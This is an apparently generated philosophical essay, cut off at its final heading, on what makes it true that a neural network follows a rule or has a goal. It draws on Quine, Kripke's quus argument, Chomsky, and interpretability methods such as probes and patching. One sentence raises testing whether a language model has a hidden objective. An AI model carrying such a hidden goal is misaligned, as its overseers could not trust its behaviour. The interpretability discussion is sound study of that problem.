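# What grounds attributing learned rules or goals to a neural network

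## What it means to say that a network follows a rule or has a goal

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses many adjustable numbers to turn inputs into outputs. Training on examples sets these numbers, whereas a programmer writes the instructions in an ordinary program. People describe trained networks much as they describe one another, saying that a network "learned to add" or that a game-playing program "wants the coin". An *attribution* is a statement that a system follows a given rule or has a given goal. Philosophers and linguists argued over what makes attributions true of people, and what justifies believing them, long before anyone made them about networks. Networks differ from people in that a researcher with access to the program can read and change every number in it.

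Suppose a network is trained to play a simple video game. Each level shows two whole numbers between 0 and 49 and a corridor of numbered doors, with a coin in front of the door whose number is the sum of the two numbers. After training, the network moves its character to that door in level after level. One observer says that the network learned to add, and another says that it wants the coin.

Both observers rely on the same record of levels and the doors the character reached, but their claims go beyond it. If the network learned to add, we would expect it to manage 60 and 12, although no level so far had a number above 49. If it wants the coin, it should follow the coin when someone moves it to the wrong door. But the coin and the sum were at the same place in every recorded level, so the network may use only the coin or only the numbers. Fifty values for each number make only 2,500 pairs,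 so the network might also contain the equivalent of a table with an entry for each pair, which would not help with 60 and 12. The same evidence is therefore compatible with several incompatible attributions, a problem called *underdetermination*. We can begin to distinguish these attributions by the network's *dispositions*, meaning what it would do in given circumstances, including circumstances that never arise.

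### How a network gets its behaviour

The basic part of a network is a unit. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function to produce the unit's *activation*. In symbols, a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is one more adjustable number. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as inputs. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

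To train a network, engineers choose a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. (For a game, they usually start from the score, and training makes the moves that led to high scores more likely.) *Gradient descent* then repeatedly calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

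A single unit that takes two inputs, x and y, and outputs w₁x + w₂y is enough to show this. Suppose both weights start at 0.5 and the first example has inputs 3 and 2 and a target output of 5. The unit outputs 2.5. With squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01, one step of gradient descent raises the first weight to 0.65 and the second to 0.60, so the output for 3 and 2 becomes 3.15. Further steps on varied examples bring both weights close to 1, so the unit outputs roughly the sum of its inputs, even though nobody programmed it to add.

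Suppose now that every training example happens to be a double, such as 3 and 3 or 8 and 8. Then any two weights that total 2 give a perfect score. On doubles, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant and the starting weights determine which pair the unit ends up with. If the weights start at 0.5 and 0.5, they end at 1 and 1. If they start at 1.5 and 0.1, they end at 1.7 and 0.3, and the unit is correct on every double but outputs 5.7 instead of 5 for 3 and 2. The range of inputs from which the examples come is the *training distribution* (here, doubles), and good results inside it don't establish what happens outside it. The example also shows that the outcome depends on the starting weights and how the training method changes them, as well as on the examples.

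So engineers write the network's layout, the loss and the updating procedure, and the rule, if there is one, is whatever the resulting weights compute. In *Pragmatist Intelligence*, Bikić and Mukherjee (2024) argue that because training keeps whatever weights fit the target function, the weights need not represent anything about the world, and a human description of what the network is doing is one interpretation of its output among many. The premise about training seems right, but it supports only the claim that the weights need not represent anything. Selecting for fit alone could still produce a network that adds, as it did with the first unit above, so we have to check whether it has done so in each case.

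### Fitting a rule and being guided by one

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) distinguished behaviour that *fits* a rule from behaviour that is *guided* by it. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule describes it correctly, whatever the cause. It is guided by the rule only if the rule helps cause it, which for Quine meant that the person knows the rule and can state it.

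Behavior can fit a rule without being guided by it. A planet's motion fits Newton's laws, but the planet doesn't use them to determine its path. A pupil who adds 47 and 38 by adding 7 and 8, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and then adding 4, 3 and 1 is guided by a rule, which she can recite if the teacher asks. Quine gave a subtler example, in which boys at two Danish schools learn English from two different grammars that are "extensionally equivalent", meaning that they allow exactly the same sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike, so both grammars fit all of them, but each grammar guides only the boys who learned from it.

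The network in the corridor does not fit neatly on either side of this distinction. It cannot state a rule, so on Quine's terms no rule guides it, just as none guides the planet. That conclusion seems too quick, because the network may contain machinery that really does add. Quine knew of a similar middle case, since Noam Chomsky and other linguists held that unstated rules guide ordinary speakers. He found the idea obscure but did not dismiss it. He wanted to know what evidence could show which of two equivalent sets of rules was guiding a speaker who could state neither. He thought the evidence had to connect with dispositions to observable behavior beyond accepting the sentences that both sets allow.

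In *Understanding "Rules"*, Hahn and Chater (1998) distinguish a regularity from a statement of that regularity, and so distinguish behaving in accordance with a rule from following it. A driver who stops at a red light because he knows the traffic regulations follows a rule, while one who stops because he likes the colour only behaves in accordance with it, though both may stop at exactly the same lights. Jeffrey Elman and colleagues had argued in their 1996 book *Rethinking Innateness* that networks trivially have rules, because a network computes a function, a function is a rule, and the weights cause the behaviour. Hahn and Chater replied that by this standard the planets also "have" the law of gravitation. On their account, a system follows a rule only if the best available theory of how its behaviour comes about includes an internal representation of the rule, and any kind of evidence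 may bear on which theory is best.

They also warned that one can rewrite any computation as a list of if–then rules, so a claim that a system "uses rules" is empty unless it specifies the level of description at which the rules are supposed to exist. They doubted that the standard networks of their day passed the test. To them, the activations between input and output looked like intermediate results, and the weights looked like plain causes that no one needed to read as statements of anything. They asked what further generalisations about a network's behaviour someone could make by reading the weights as statements, and knew of none that anyone had proposed. Their answer covers only research up to 1998, but the question is still worth asking about any claim that a network contains a rule.

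A network may not need to represent a rule in order to be guided by it. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, points out that a computer program can have a rule in two ways. The rule may be stored in memory, where the program can look it up and reason from it, or it may be an instruction that the machine simply carries out. In the second case, he argues, the machine does not know or believe the rule, but the rule still explains its behaviour. For networks, the useful sense of "guided" covers both cases. A rule guides a system when the system behaves as the rule describes because something in it embodies the rule, whether or not the system can state it. Anyone who claims that a rule guides a particular network therefore has to identify what in the network embodies that rule.

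### What makes an attribution true, and what else it might have going for it

The *constitutive ground* of an attribution is the fact that makes it true, and its *evidential ground* is the set of observations that justify believing it. If someone says it is raining, the constitutive ground is water falling outside, and the evidential ground might be wet umbrellas in the hall. Nobody confuses the two in this case, but they are easy to confuse when the claim is that a network follows a rule. A long run of correct sums looks like proof that the network is adding, and to some people it also looks like all that adding could amount to.

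The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that Saul Kripke's sceptical argument concerns what constitutes following a rule. The sceptic grants a speaker access to every fact about his own mind and behaviour, and still asks which of those facts makes it true that he meant addition. More evidence of the ordinary sort would therefore not help the speaker answer.

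The same question applies to goals. Actions can accord or fail to accord with a desire, just as they can with a rule. In the encyclopedia's example, smoking a Café Crème does not satisfy someone's desire to smoke a Bolivar Number 3. If it is unclear what fact settles which answers accord with a person's rule, it is equally unclear what fact settles which outcomes accord with their desire. The claim that a network "wants the coin" is then no better grounded than the claim that it "learned to add".

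A network might count as following a rule or having a goal because of its dispositions or because of some mechanism inside it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Their candidates include its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other internal states. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) instead places the ground outside the network. Following Wittgenstein, it argues that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. If that is right, even a perfect description of the weights could not by itself show that the network follows the rule. It could still show what produces the sums, which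 is what people want to know for many purposes, such as predicting the network's answer to 60 + 12.

Usefulness is a third thing, easy to mistake for truth. Cummins begins from a remark that the philosopher Daniel Dennett reports. The designer of one chess program said of a rival program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, because one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, yet nothing in the program stated any such aim. Cummins works out several ways in which this could come about:

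- The program might construct the goal during play, from a general instruction to bring out the highest-rated piece in certain circumstances.
- It might consider its pieces from the lowest-rated upwards and score moves by their aggressiveness. Few early moves are aggressive, so it would reject them and reach the queen too soon.
- Good opponents might play in a way that leaves the queen as the only defence for the knights. Early queen moves are then, Cummins remarks, really the opponent's goal.
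- It might contain a plain instruction to bring the queen out early, and carry it out without representing it.

An opponent at the board would make the same prediction in all four cases, but Cummins would say that the program has the goal only in the first. The cases also differ in what would stop the behaviour. A new way of scoring moves would stop it in the second case, and weaker opponents would stop it in the third, but neither change need affect a program with the plain instruction. An attribution can therefore be useful for prediction even if the person making it is wrong, or has no opinion, about what produces the behaviour, but the prediction may then fail as soon as conditions change.

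### Probes and interventions

Someone playing against a chess computer has to guess how it works from its moves, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field Williams and colleagues write about, examine a network's internals directly. They want a *mechanistic explanation*, an account of how the network's parts and their interactions produce its behaviour. The network's answers alone rarely provide one, because many different procedures can give the same answers. Behaviour is still useful evidence, since odd failures in unusual cases can point to one procedure over another, as the answer 5.7 did for the unit trained only on doubles.

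Researchers can use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a piece of information from a network's activations. For the corridor game, a researcher would record one layer's activations over thousands of levels, train the probe to predict the sum from them, and then test it on new levels. If the probe succeeds, that layer contains information about the sum, but the network may not use it. The coin's position is also a confound in this game because it reveals the sum, so a probe that seems to detect the sum 72 may instead be detecting that the coin is at the 72nd door.

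In an *intervention*, the researcher changes the network's activations or weights and observes how its output changes. Ablation removes part of the network, for instance by setting that part's activations to zero. Patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and steering pushes activations in a chosen direction. For example, the researcher might take the activations that seem to represent the sum in a level showing 3 and 4, and patch them into a run on a level showing 20 and 9. If the character then walks to door 7, the network was using the patched activations. To establish whether they represent the sum or a coin's position, she would still need to test levels where the two correspond to different doors.

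Williams and colleagues recount a dispute that shows why the second tool is necessary. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that could tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and they described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that existing probes of this kind generalised badly. They also argued that a state that carries information is a belief only if it drives behaviour that suits its content. Marks and Tegmark responded with new datasets, and with interventions to test whether the activations affected the model's output.

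The discussion so far assumes that experiments could support or undermine an attribution. The first question in each case is whether they could, whether the subject is a person doing addition or a language model that may have a hidden objective. Kripke's sceptic holds that there is no fact for the experiments to test. Chomsky replied that attributing a rule is an ordinary empirical hypothesis, part of a theory of how the speaker is built. If Chomsky is right, the remaining question is how complete that theory has to be. It might be enough to test behaviour, by moving the coin in the corridor or trying addition with larger numbers. It might also be necessary to patch activations, or to account for every weight and the training that set it. Completeness may also depend on the level of description, because Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one true division into parts, and a theory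 that covers everything at one level may leave things out at another.

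## A person who adds: Kripke's sceptical argument

Kripke, an American philosopher and logician, set out his argument in the 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. He took it from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings, though he doubted that Wittgenstein would have approved of every formulation. The argument's main example is a person adding two numbers.

Suppose someone has done a great many additions, but never with a number as high as 57. A friend asks her what 68 + 57 is, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. In the past, he claims, she did not use "+" for addition at all. She used it for a different function, which Kripke calls *quus*:

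- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Her earlier answers cannot refute the sceptic, because she has only ever added numbers below 57, and for those numbers quus gives the same result as addition. Both functions give 22 for 12 and 10, and 112 for 56 and 56. If she had added larger numbers, the sceptic would have picked a larger threshold. He can always find one, because she can only have added finitely many numbers.

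Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild and that anyone who made it sincerely would be crazy, but it is not logically impossible. So if it is false, there should be some fact about her that makes it false, and Kripke asks what that fact is.

### What the sceptic grants

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which 125 could be correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57, which nobody disputes. It is also the right answer to the question "68 + 57 = ?" if she uses "+" for addition, and the sceptic disputes only that she uses it this way.

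Kripke's challenge is about what would make it true that the woman meant plus and not quus, not about whether her memory is reliable. He claims that someone who knew every fact about her would still find none that made this true.

The sceptic talks about the past only because he needs words with settled meanings to state his challenge. Once he has made his case about what she meant yesterday, the same reasoning applies to what she means now.

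Kripke holds that any answer to the sceptic must identify the fact that makes it true that she meant plus, and show why that fact justifies her in saying 125.

### Instructions, images and simplicity

She never told herself that 68 + 57 makes 125. The difficulty, as Kripke puts it in a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, is that she gave herself only finitely many examples, and the question is which function they were examples of. She may reply that she learned a general instruction: to add x and y, count out x marbles in one heap and y in another, push the heaps together and count the result.

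But the instruction is in words too, and the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant *quount*, where quounting a heap gives the ordinary count unless the heap came from joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case quounting gives 5. Any further instruction about how to count will also be in words, so she either goes on for ever or stops at an instruction that supposedly needs no interpretation. If she stops, the sceptic will ask why that instruction needs none when the others did.

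Mental images have much the same problem. McNally and McNally, in *Chomsky and Wittgenstein on Linguistic Competence*, recount Wittgenstein's example of a person who pictures a cube on hearing the word "cube". The picture doesn't force him to apply the word only to cubes, because under an unusual method of projection it would also fit a triangular prism. Likewise, an image of two heaps of marbles coming together fits quounting as well as counting. Kripke also considers a distinctive feeling that might accompany meaning plus. Even if there were one, it is hard to see how she could work out from a feeling she had last year what to say about 68 and 57 today.

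The most natural reply is probably that plus is simpler, since it has no arbitrary threshold. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reports Kripke's objection that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. DeLancey, in *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation*, adds that for Kripke simplicity would not justify the person's answer either, because it is a reason for preferring one hypothesis about a fact to another, while the sceptic asks what the fact is. The person also doesn't seem to discover what she means by looking for the simplest theory of her past answers. This last objection has less force when a researcher studies a network from outside, since the researcher has to infer what the network is doing anyway, and simplicity may be good evidence for that.

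### Dispositions

A more promising candidate is what the woman would do if asked. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would shatter if someone did. In the same way, she may have been disposed to answer 125 to "68 + 57" long before her friend asked. On this view, if she had meant quus, she would have been disposed to answer 5. This rules out quus as first defined, so Kripke raises three new objections.

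The first is that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can therefore define a function that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *skaddition*. It gives the sum when the numbers are small enough for her to have a disposition to add them, and 5 otherwise, so every answer she would give fits both addition and skaddition.

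Kripke objects that we have no idea what she would say if we idealised her by giving her a larger brain and a longer life. The extra brain matter might drive her mad or make her follow a quus-like rule. If we stipulate that the larger brain lets her carry out her intentions about "+", we assume that she has a definite intention, which is what the sceptic asked us to establish.

His next objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and so answers 28 to "19 + 19". We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function like addition but without carrying, and 28 is the correct answer.

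Finally, a disposition concerns what someone will say, not what she ought to say given what she means. If she means addition, she should answer 125, even when she is tired and about to say 115. Kripke thought that nearly all the objections to dispositions reduced to this one. Philosophers still argue over whether meaning involves an "ought" of this kind. This objection may not matter much to someone who only wants to explain and predict a network's outputs, because any "ought" can come from the people who use the network. The problems of finitude and error would remain, though, because they concern which function the network computes.

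### What Kripke says about machines

In a long footnote to the 1982 book, and then in lectures in 1984, Kripke discussed whether a machine could do better than a person here, since we can inspect its parts. Burgess worked from a transcript of one of these lectures, in which Kripke said he was speaking for himself and not for Wittgenstein. He was arguing against *functionalism*, the view that mental states are like the states of a program, which can run on gears, electronics or a brain.

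Kripke first compares the brain to a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed amount of memory. Such a machine can add numbers of any length if it receives them column by column, because it only has to store the carry. It cannot do the same for multiplication. So if multiplying means running a program that gives the product for every pair of numbers, nothing with a fixed memory can multiply.

A functionalist can reply that the program is abstract and has unlimited memory, and that the brain or the calculator merely implements it. But every physical implementation sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down for good. Burgess imagines a function called *nultiplication*, which gives the product for numbers below some N and zero otherwise, where N is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. No machine will ever produce an output that distinguishes this function from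 multiplication, so the functionalist still has to explain why we should say that a calculator multiplies rather than nultiplies.

Kripke replies that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what it is supposed to do, which its physical properties alone do not determine. He is answering the suggestion that the machine would give the product if it never malfunctioned or broke down, and Burgess considers this reply the crucial point in the whole discussion. Suppose a calculator displays 5 for 68 + 57. It is broken if it is an adding machine, but working well if it is a quadding machine. A complete physical description would explain how the 5 got onto the display, but we could not learn from it which kind of machine this is. We can say that the calculator malfunctions *as an implementation of a given program*, and this may well be a physical matter, but we still have to choose the program.

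With an ordinary calculator we choose without noticing, because we know that its designers meant it to add. If the same object had simply fallen from the sky, there would be no designer whose intentions we could consult. Kripke thinks that the brain is in this position. No human being designed it, and even if a god did, the god would have to tell us what it was for. (The designer's intentions are no final resting place either, since the sceptic can ask what makes it true that the designer meant addition.)

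Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that the usual theory of physical computation can answer Kripke's argument without circularity, given at most a small and natural addition. Burgess presents the argument sympathetically but cannot see how it would extend to versions of functionalism that define mental states by their causes and effects without mentioning programs.

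### A program that nobody wrote

A trained network is somewhere between the calculator and the object from the sky. Engineers wrote the instructions for multiplying activations by weights and adding up the results. If a faulty chip gets one of those multiplications wrong, that is a malfunction in the ordinary sense, because the engineers intended the correct product. They also intended the network as a whole to add. But they had no procedure for adding in mind when they trained it, so we cannot learn from their intentions which procedure the weights implement, or even whether the network computes addition.

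A wrong sum may be a failure by the engineers' standards even though every part of the network did exactly what its weights determine. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) describes such a case under the heading "a quus found by training". Machines trained on binary sums of up to ten symbols were correct at those lengths, but scored only between 72.2 and 83.2% at lengths from 41 to 500. When they added two random 100-bit numbers, errors became more common towards the higher bits. The paper's explanation is that training on up to ten symbols is compatible with another rule, which matches addition on the training sums but differs from it beyond them. The machines fail by the standard of addition, but it would be odd to say that they were really adding and kept making mistakes, when nothing in their training had ruled out the other rule.

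Unlike Kripke's quus, this one was revealed by testing longer sums. If a network accepts only numbers up to 999, a researcher can test all million ordered pairs and rule out every quus-like function that departs from addition within that range. She could also look for anything in the weights that would make the network treat numbers above 57 differently. Neither step rules out a function that departs from addition only for numbers too large for the network to take in. To that extent Kripke's argument applies to networks, but it applies equally to people and pocket calculators, so it gives no special reason to deny that networks add. The researcher can also claim only that the network adds numbers up to 999, which is enough for most predictions anyone would want to make.

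### Agreement with other people

Kripke rejects the conclusion that nobody means anything by any word, which he calls "insane and intolerable". It would also make the sceptic's own words meaningless. On Wittgenstein's behalf he offers a *sceptical solution*, which accepts that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demanded and tries to show that our ordinary talk never depended on one. He asks when people may say "Jones means addition" and what use it is to them, rather than what would make it true.

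Roughly, other people may say that Jones means addition by "plus" when his answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes are not bizarre. Such judgments are useful in everyday life. For example, a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who will keep counting as the customer does. If someone had lived alone since birth, nobody could disagree with him, so whatever seemed right to him would be right, and we could not distinguish his following a rule from his merely thinking that he did.

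The philosopher Simon Blackburn objects that a community is in no better position than a single person. Its members will only ever do finitely many sums, so skaddition fits their answers too, and whatever seems right to the whole community will be right. Kripke can partly answer this, because he does not offer agreement as the fact that makes an attribution true. Paul Boghossian's objection is more damaging. If there are proper and improper occasions for saying "Jones means addition", a rule governs that sentence, and the sceptic can ask what makes it that rule and not a quus-like one. The solution therefore seems to need the kind of fact it gave up.

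The sceptical solution also has a practical drawback for networks. A network that looks up each answer in a table may agree with us as well as one that carries digits, so agreement does not help us tell them apart. Kripke accepts something close to this. In a footnote that McNally and McNally quote, he says that on Wittgenstein's view attributions of rules neither state facts nor explain behaviour. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), which applies Kripke's example to language models, points out that other speakers in a community go on correcting a person, whereas a model under test is compared only with a fixed record of past judgements.

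### Straight replies

A *straight* reply names a fact and defends it against the sceptic, as Blackburn does with dispositions. A glass on Earth would break if struck near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. He suggests that a person's dispositions with small numbers similarly extend to huge ones, because we can imagine her repeating the same procedures more often. Boghossian replies that the glass could be at Alpha Centauri without changing its nature, but a person who could handle those numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that does not mean she now has the potential to become world champion.

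Blackburn's reply seems more plausible if the process treats each column of digits alike, because a longer sum then needs more time and paper but no larger memory. But the Stanford Encyclopedia objects to his use of "procedures", because using a procedure is already following a rule. To avoid this objection, we would have to describe the process in purely physical terms, which would raise Kripke's question about malfunctions again.

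Jared Warren tries to deal with errors by counting only dispositions in normal situations, in which the person is sober, rested and clear-headed. Jones means addition if, in such situations, he reliably gives the sum and the share of his answers that are wrong approaches zero. But Jones could reliably give the sum while meaning some quus-like function, and so be reliably wrong. This seems hard to rule out without putting what Jones means into the definition of a normal situation. Paul Horwich addresses the "ought" instead, arguing that plain facts can have consequences for what we ought to do, given general principles such as that one should believe the truth. If 68 + 57 is 125, one ought to believe it. That may answer the objection that dispositions are merely descriptive, but it doesn't settle which function the dispositions pick out.

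David Lewis appealed to a fact outside the speaker, that some properties are more *natural* than others. Things that share a natural property are alike, whatever anyone thinks. Instances of adding resemble one another in a way that instances of quadding do not, because quadding works one way for small numbers and another way for large ones. So when the facts about a speaker fit both, addition is the better candidate for what she means. Since naturalness doesn't depend on us, Lewis avoids Kripke's worry about human measures of simplicity. But Burgess says he can only respond with an incredulous stare, and Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions.

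*Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) more modestly tries to define precisely what "going on in the same way" means for functions on lists. It requires a function to behave predictably when we remove elements from the list. Reversing a list meets this requirement, because deleting every 3 before reversing gives the same result as deleting every 3 afterwards. Symmetry conditions like this can rule out many strange continuations, and one could check whether a network satisfies them. The paper concedes that the sceptic could raise his doubts about these conditions too, so it does not claim to have answered him.

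The remaining reply is that meaning addition is a primitive fact, which we cannot explain in terms of behaviour, brain states or anything else. Kripke admits that this may be irrefutable, but he calls it desperate because it leaves mysterious how a finite mind could be in a state that settles infinitely many cases, and how the person could know that she was in it. Crispin Wright thinks the first part is no mystery. If I intend to prosecute anyone who trespasses on my land, my intention covers any number of trespassers I have never thought of. Wright agrees that self-knowledge needs an explanation and has tried to give one. Colin McGinn points out that lacking a theory of something is a poor reason to doubt that it exists.

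For a person, this may be the best reply, since it keeps the ordinary belief that she meant addition and the sceptic has not shown it to be false. It helps much less with a network, because we have no independent reason to think that a network is in such a state, and a researcher who had measured every weight would not know what else to look for. If experiments are to support attributions to networks, the facts that make those attributions true should be ones that experiments can provide evidence about. Chomsky, who called Kripke's challenge the most interesting general criticism of his programme in linguistics, thought that the facts about people were already of this kind.

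## A speaker of a language: Chomsky's reply

Chomsky, an American linguist, founded *generative grammar*, a research programme that attributes rules to people to explain how they produce and understand sentences that are new to them. English speakers accept "I gave the book to John" and reject "I the book to John gave", although few could say what rule the second breaks. Chomsky holds that they have *tacit knowledge* of the rule, an internal state that explains their behaviour as knowledge of the rule would, though they cannot state the rule. If Kripke's sceptic is right, there is no fact about which rule they know.

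### Competence and I-language

Chomsky (1965) called a speaker's knowledge of her language her *competence* and her use of it her *performance*. Performance also depends on memory, attention and changes of plan, so a recording of ordinary talk contains many false starts and broken rules. People understand "The mouse the cat bit died", for example, but most cannot follow "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died". Linguists usually say that the same rules allow both sentences and that the longer one demands too much of the listener's memory.

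By 1986 Chomsky was using the term *I-language* for what he had earlier called competence. An I-language is the system of linguistic rules or principles realised in one person's mind. The "I" stands for "internal", "individual" and "intensional". "Intensional" here means that an I-language is a particular procedure for building sentences, so two different procedures that yield the same set of sentences, as Quine's two English grammars do, are two I-languages. Chomsky (2014) describes I-language as a biological property of humans, mostly in the brain, and treats the set of sentences as a derivative notion at best.

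Kripke saw that his argument threatened all this. Someone might answer his point about mistakes by saying that Smith, who forgets to carry, is competent at addition and merely performs badly. Kripke replied that this is circular, because we cannot say what Smith is competent at until we know which rule he follows. In another footnote, which McNally and McNally quote, he observed that linguists explain a person's particular utterances by her grasp of rules for infinitely many sentences, and that Wittgenstein would not permit such explanations. If attributions of rules neither state facts nor explain behaviour, linguists cannot use the notion of "competence" as they want to. Kripke concluded only that the notion needed "serious reconsideration". He even found some of Chomsky's views congenial to Wittgenstein's, since both held that children go on to new sentences as they do because of the nature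 of our species, not because logic compels them to.

### Attributing a rule as a hypothesis about the speaker

Chomsky's reply, which fills chapter 4 of *Knowledge of Language* (1986), begins with something of a concession to the sceptic: a speaker can offer no reasons for following a rule rather than a deviant one. She follows it because she is built that way, and Chomsky thought the sceptic needed no further answer. But a linguist studying her from outside can still ask what state she is in.

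For Chomsky this is a state of the *language faculty*, a part of the mind or brain that he compared to an organ such as the heart. Every child starts with the same initial state, which contains principles common to all human languages. Some of these principles have *parameters*, which work like switches that the child's experience sets. One parameter determines whether a phrase's main word, its *head*, comes before or after the words that complete it. In English the head comes first, as "gave" does in "gave the book to John", whereas in Japanese it comes last. Once the child has set the parameters and learned the vocabulary, the faculty is in a mature state, and her I-language is part of that state.

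Earlier in the book, Chomsky says that statements about an I-language are true or false in much the way that statements about the chemical structure of benzene are. The comparison is apt because a chemical formula does not determine a structure. Several other compounds share benzene's formula, C₆H₆, but their atoms are joined differently. In 1865 August Kekulé proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, and chemists tested the idea by counting the distinct compounds they could make from benzene, although they had no physical theory of the chemical bond. Similarly, Chomsky holds, in a passage quoted in Scholz's *'Kriptenstein's' Skeptical Paradox and Chomsky's Reply*, that a speaker may use one I-language and not another "even if the two generate the same class of expressions".

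Any kind of evidence may bear on which set of rules a speaker uses. Linguists mostly rely on speakers' judgements about sentences, but Chomsky also mentions experiments on perception, the way children learn, the effects of brain damage, and even biochemistry. Data from Japanese can help decide between two theories of an English speaker, because if the data change the theory of the initial state from which children learn language, they also change which mature states the theory allows an English-speaking child to reach.

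Chomsky disagrees with Kripke about the calculator that fell from the sky. He says that if an IBM PC fell instead, we could learn something from its inputs and outputs, and then develop a theory that distinguished its hardware, memory, operating system and program. He sees no important difference between such a theory and a theory of the interior of the sun, or of how a cockroach walks.

That seems right as an account of how the investigation would go, but it does not quite answer Kripke's point. A theory of the sun never has to attribute mistakes to the sun, but if we describe the PC as running a certain program, we imply that some of its possible outputs would be errors. Chomsky's answer depends on whether a theory of a speaker must also imply that some of the things she might say would be errors.

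### Children, dialects and Crusoe

Chomsky spends much of the chapter arguing against the sceptical solution, which holds that we attribute a rule to someone when her answers agree with ours often enough. His counterexample is a child who says "sleeped". She is following a rule that adds "-ed" to verbs, although no adult around her would say "sleeped". On Chomsky's view, calling her rule incorrect only means that it differs from the adults' rule. If a disease killed everyone who says "slept", her form would become the correct one without any change in her head.

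Visitors from another dialect area may say "I want for to do it myself" or "he went to symphony". We don't expect them to answer as we do, but we still say that they follow rules. Chomsky thinks it makes no more sense to ask whose rules are correct than to ask whether English or French is correct. *Language and Problems of Knowledge*, a lecture he gave in Madrid in April 1986, discusses people who use "livid" to mean "flushed", contrary to the dictionary. If all dictionaries and all memory of them disappeared, "livid" would simply mean "flushed". He concludes that the supposed error has to do with authority and class, and is no concern of a science of language.

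A dialect speaker agrees with other people, though not with us, so these cases don't yet refute the view that rules require some community. Chomsky's harder case is a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth. Kripke allowed that we can say Crusoe follows rules if we take him into our community by applying our usual tests to him. But Chomsky's Crusoe responds differently from us. If sharing a "form of life" means sharing responses, he doesn't share ours, and the account wrongly implies that he doesn't follow rules. If it means sharing the constraints of our species, he does share ours, but then someone can follow a rule that he shares with nobody, which the argument was supposed to rule out. On Chomsky's own account, Crusoe began in the same initial state as everyone else but reached a different mature state, and a theory of that mature state would explain what he does.

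McNally and McNally object that appealing to Crusoe's language faculty leaves the sceptic's question unanswered, since we can still ask of any state why it embodies one rule and not a deviant one. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to people who live among others. Chomsky's dilemma is still a reason not to make agreement with others the test for having a rule.

Chomsky also denies that the rules of Jones's language entail anything about what Jones ought to do. Jones may have good reason not to observe them, and "they would still be his rules". For instance, he might always override his own rule to sound like his neighbours, so that his behaviour fits their rule while his language faculty contains another. This removes Kripke's strongest demand, that the fact we are looking for should justify the speaker's answer. The fact only has to explain why the speaker finds some sentences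 acceptable and others not.

### How complete the theory has to be

Chomsky writes that the linguist tries to construct a complete theory, the best one possible, of the relevant aspects of how Jones is built, "of the kind of machine he is, if one likes". He doesn't explain what part completeness plays, and there are at least three ways to read him:

- On the *constitutive reading*, a complete theory would describe the facts that make the attribution true. Jones has the rule if his language faculty really is in the state that the theory describes, whether or not anyone ever finds the theory.
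- On the *ideal-limit reading*, the attribution is true if it would belong to the theory that investigators would accept once they had all possible evidence.
- On the *assertion reading*, nobody is entitled to attribute the rule until a complete theory is available.

The assertion reading fits the text worst. Chomsky says we could learn something about the fallen PC from its inputs and outputs. Throughout his career he attributed rules to speakers without a theory of how neurons embody them, just as Kekulé could attribute structures to molecules without a theory of the chemical bond. His qualification "the best one possible" would also be odd if incompleteness ruled out the attribution.

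The ideal-limit reading is harder to exclude. Chomsky tends to say that calling a rule psychologically real just means that the theory attributing it is true, and one could understand a true theory as one that survives all the evidence. But Cain (2005), in *Confronting Philosophical Objections to Chomskyan Linguistics*, reports that Chomsky readily accepts that the observable evidence underdetermines linguistic theories, as it does theories in other sciences. If two theories fit all the evidence equally well, the ideal-limit reading would imply that there was no fact about which was true. Chomsky does not draw that conclusion, just as chemists do not define the structure of benzene as whatever future chemists will agree on.

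So the text best supports the constitutive reading. Even on that reading, the theory need only cover the *relevant* aspects of Jones and could leave out the blood supply to his brain. The evidence needed to assert an attribution is a separate matter, and Chomsky asks for no more than other sciences require. An engineer could therefore have good evidence that a network adds without a complete account of its weights, but the attribution would be true only if the network's internal organisation were as she claims.

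### Describing the state without mentioning rules

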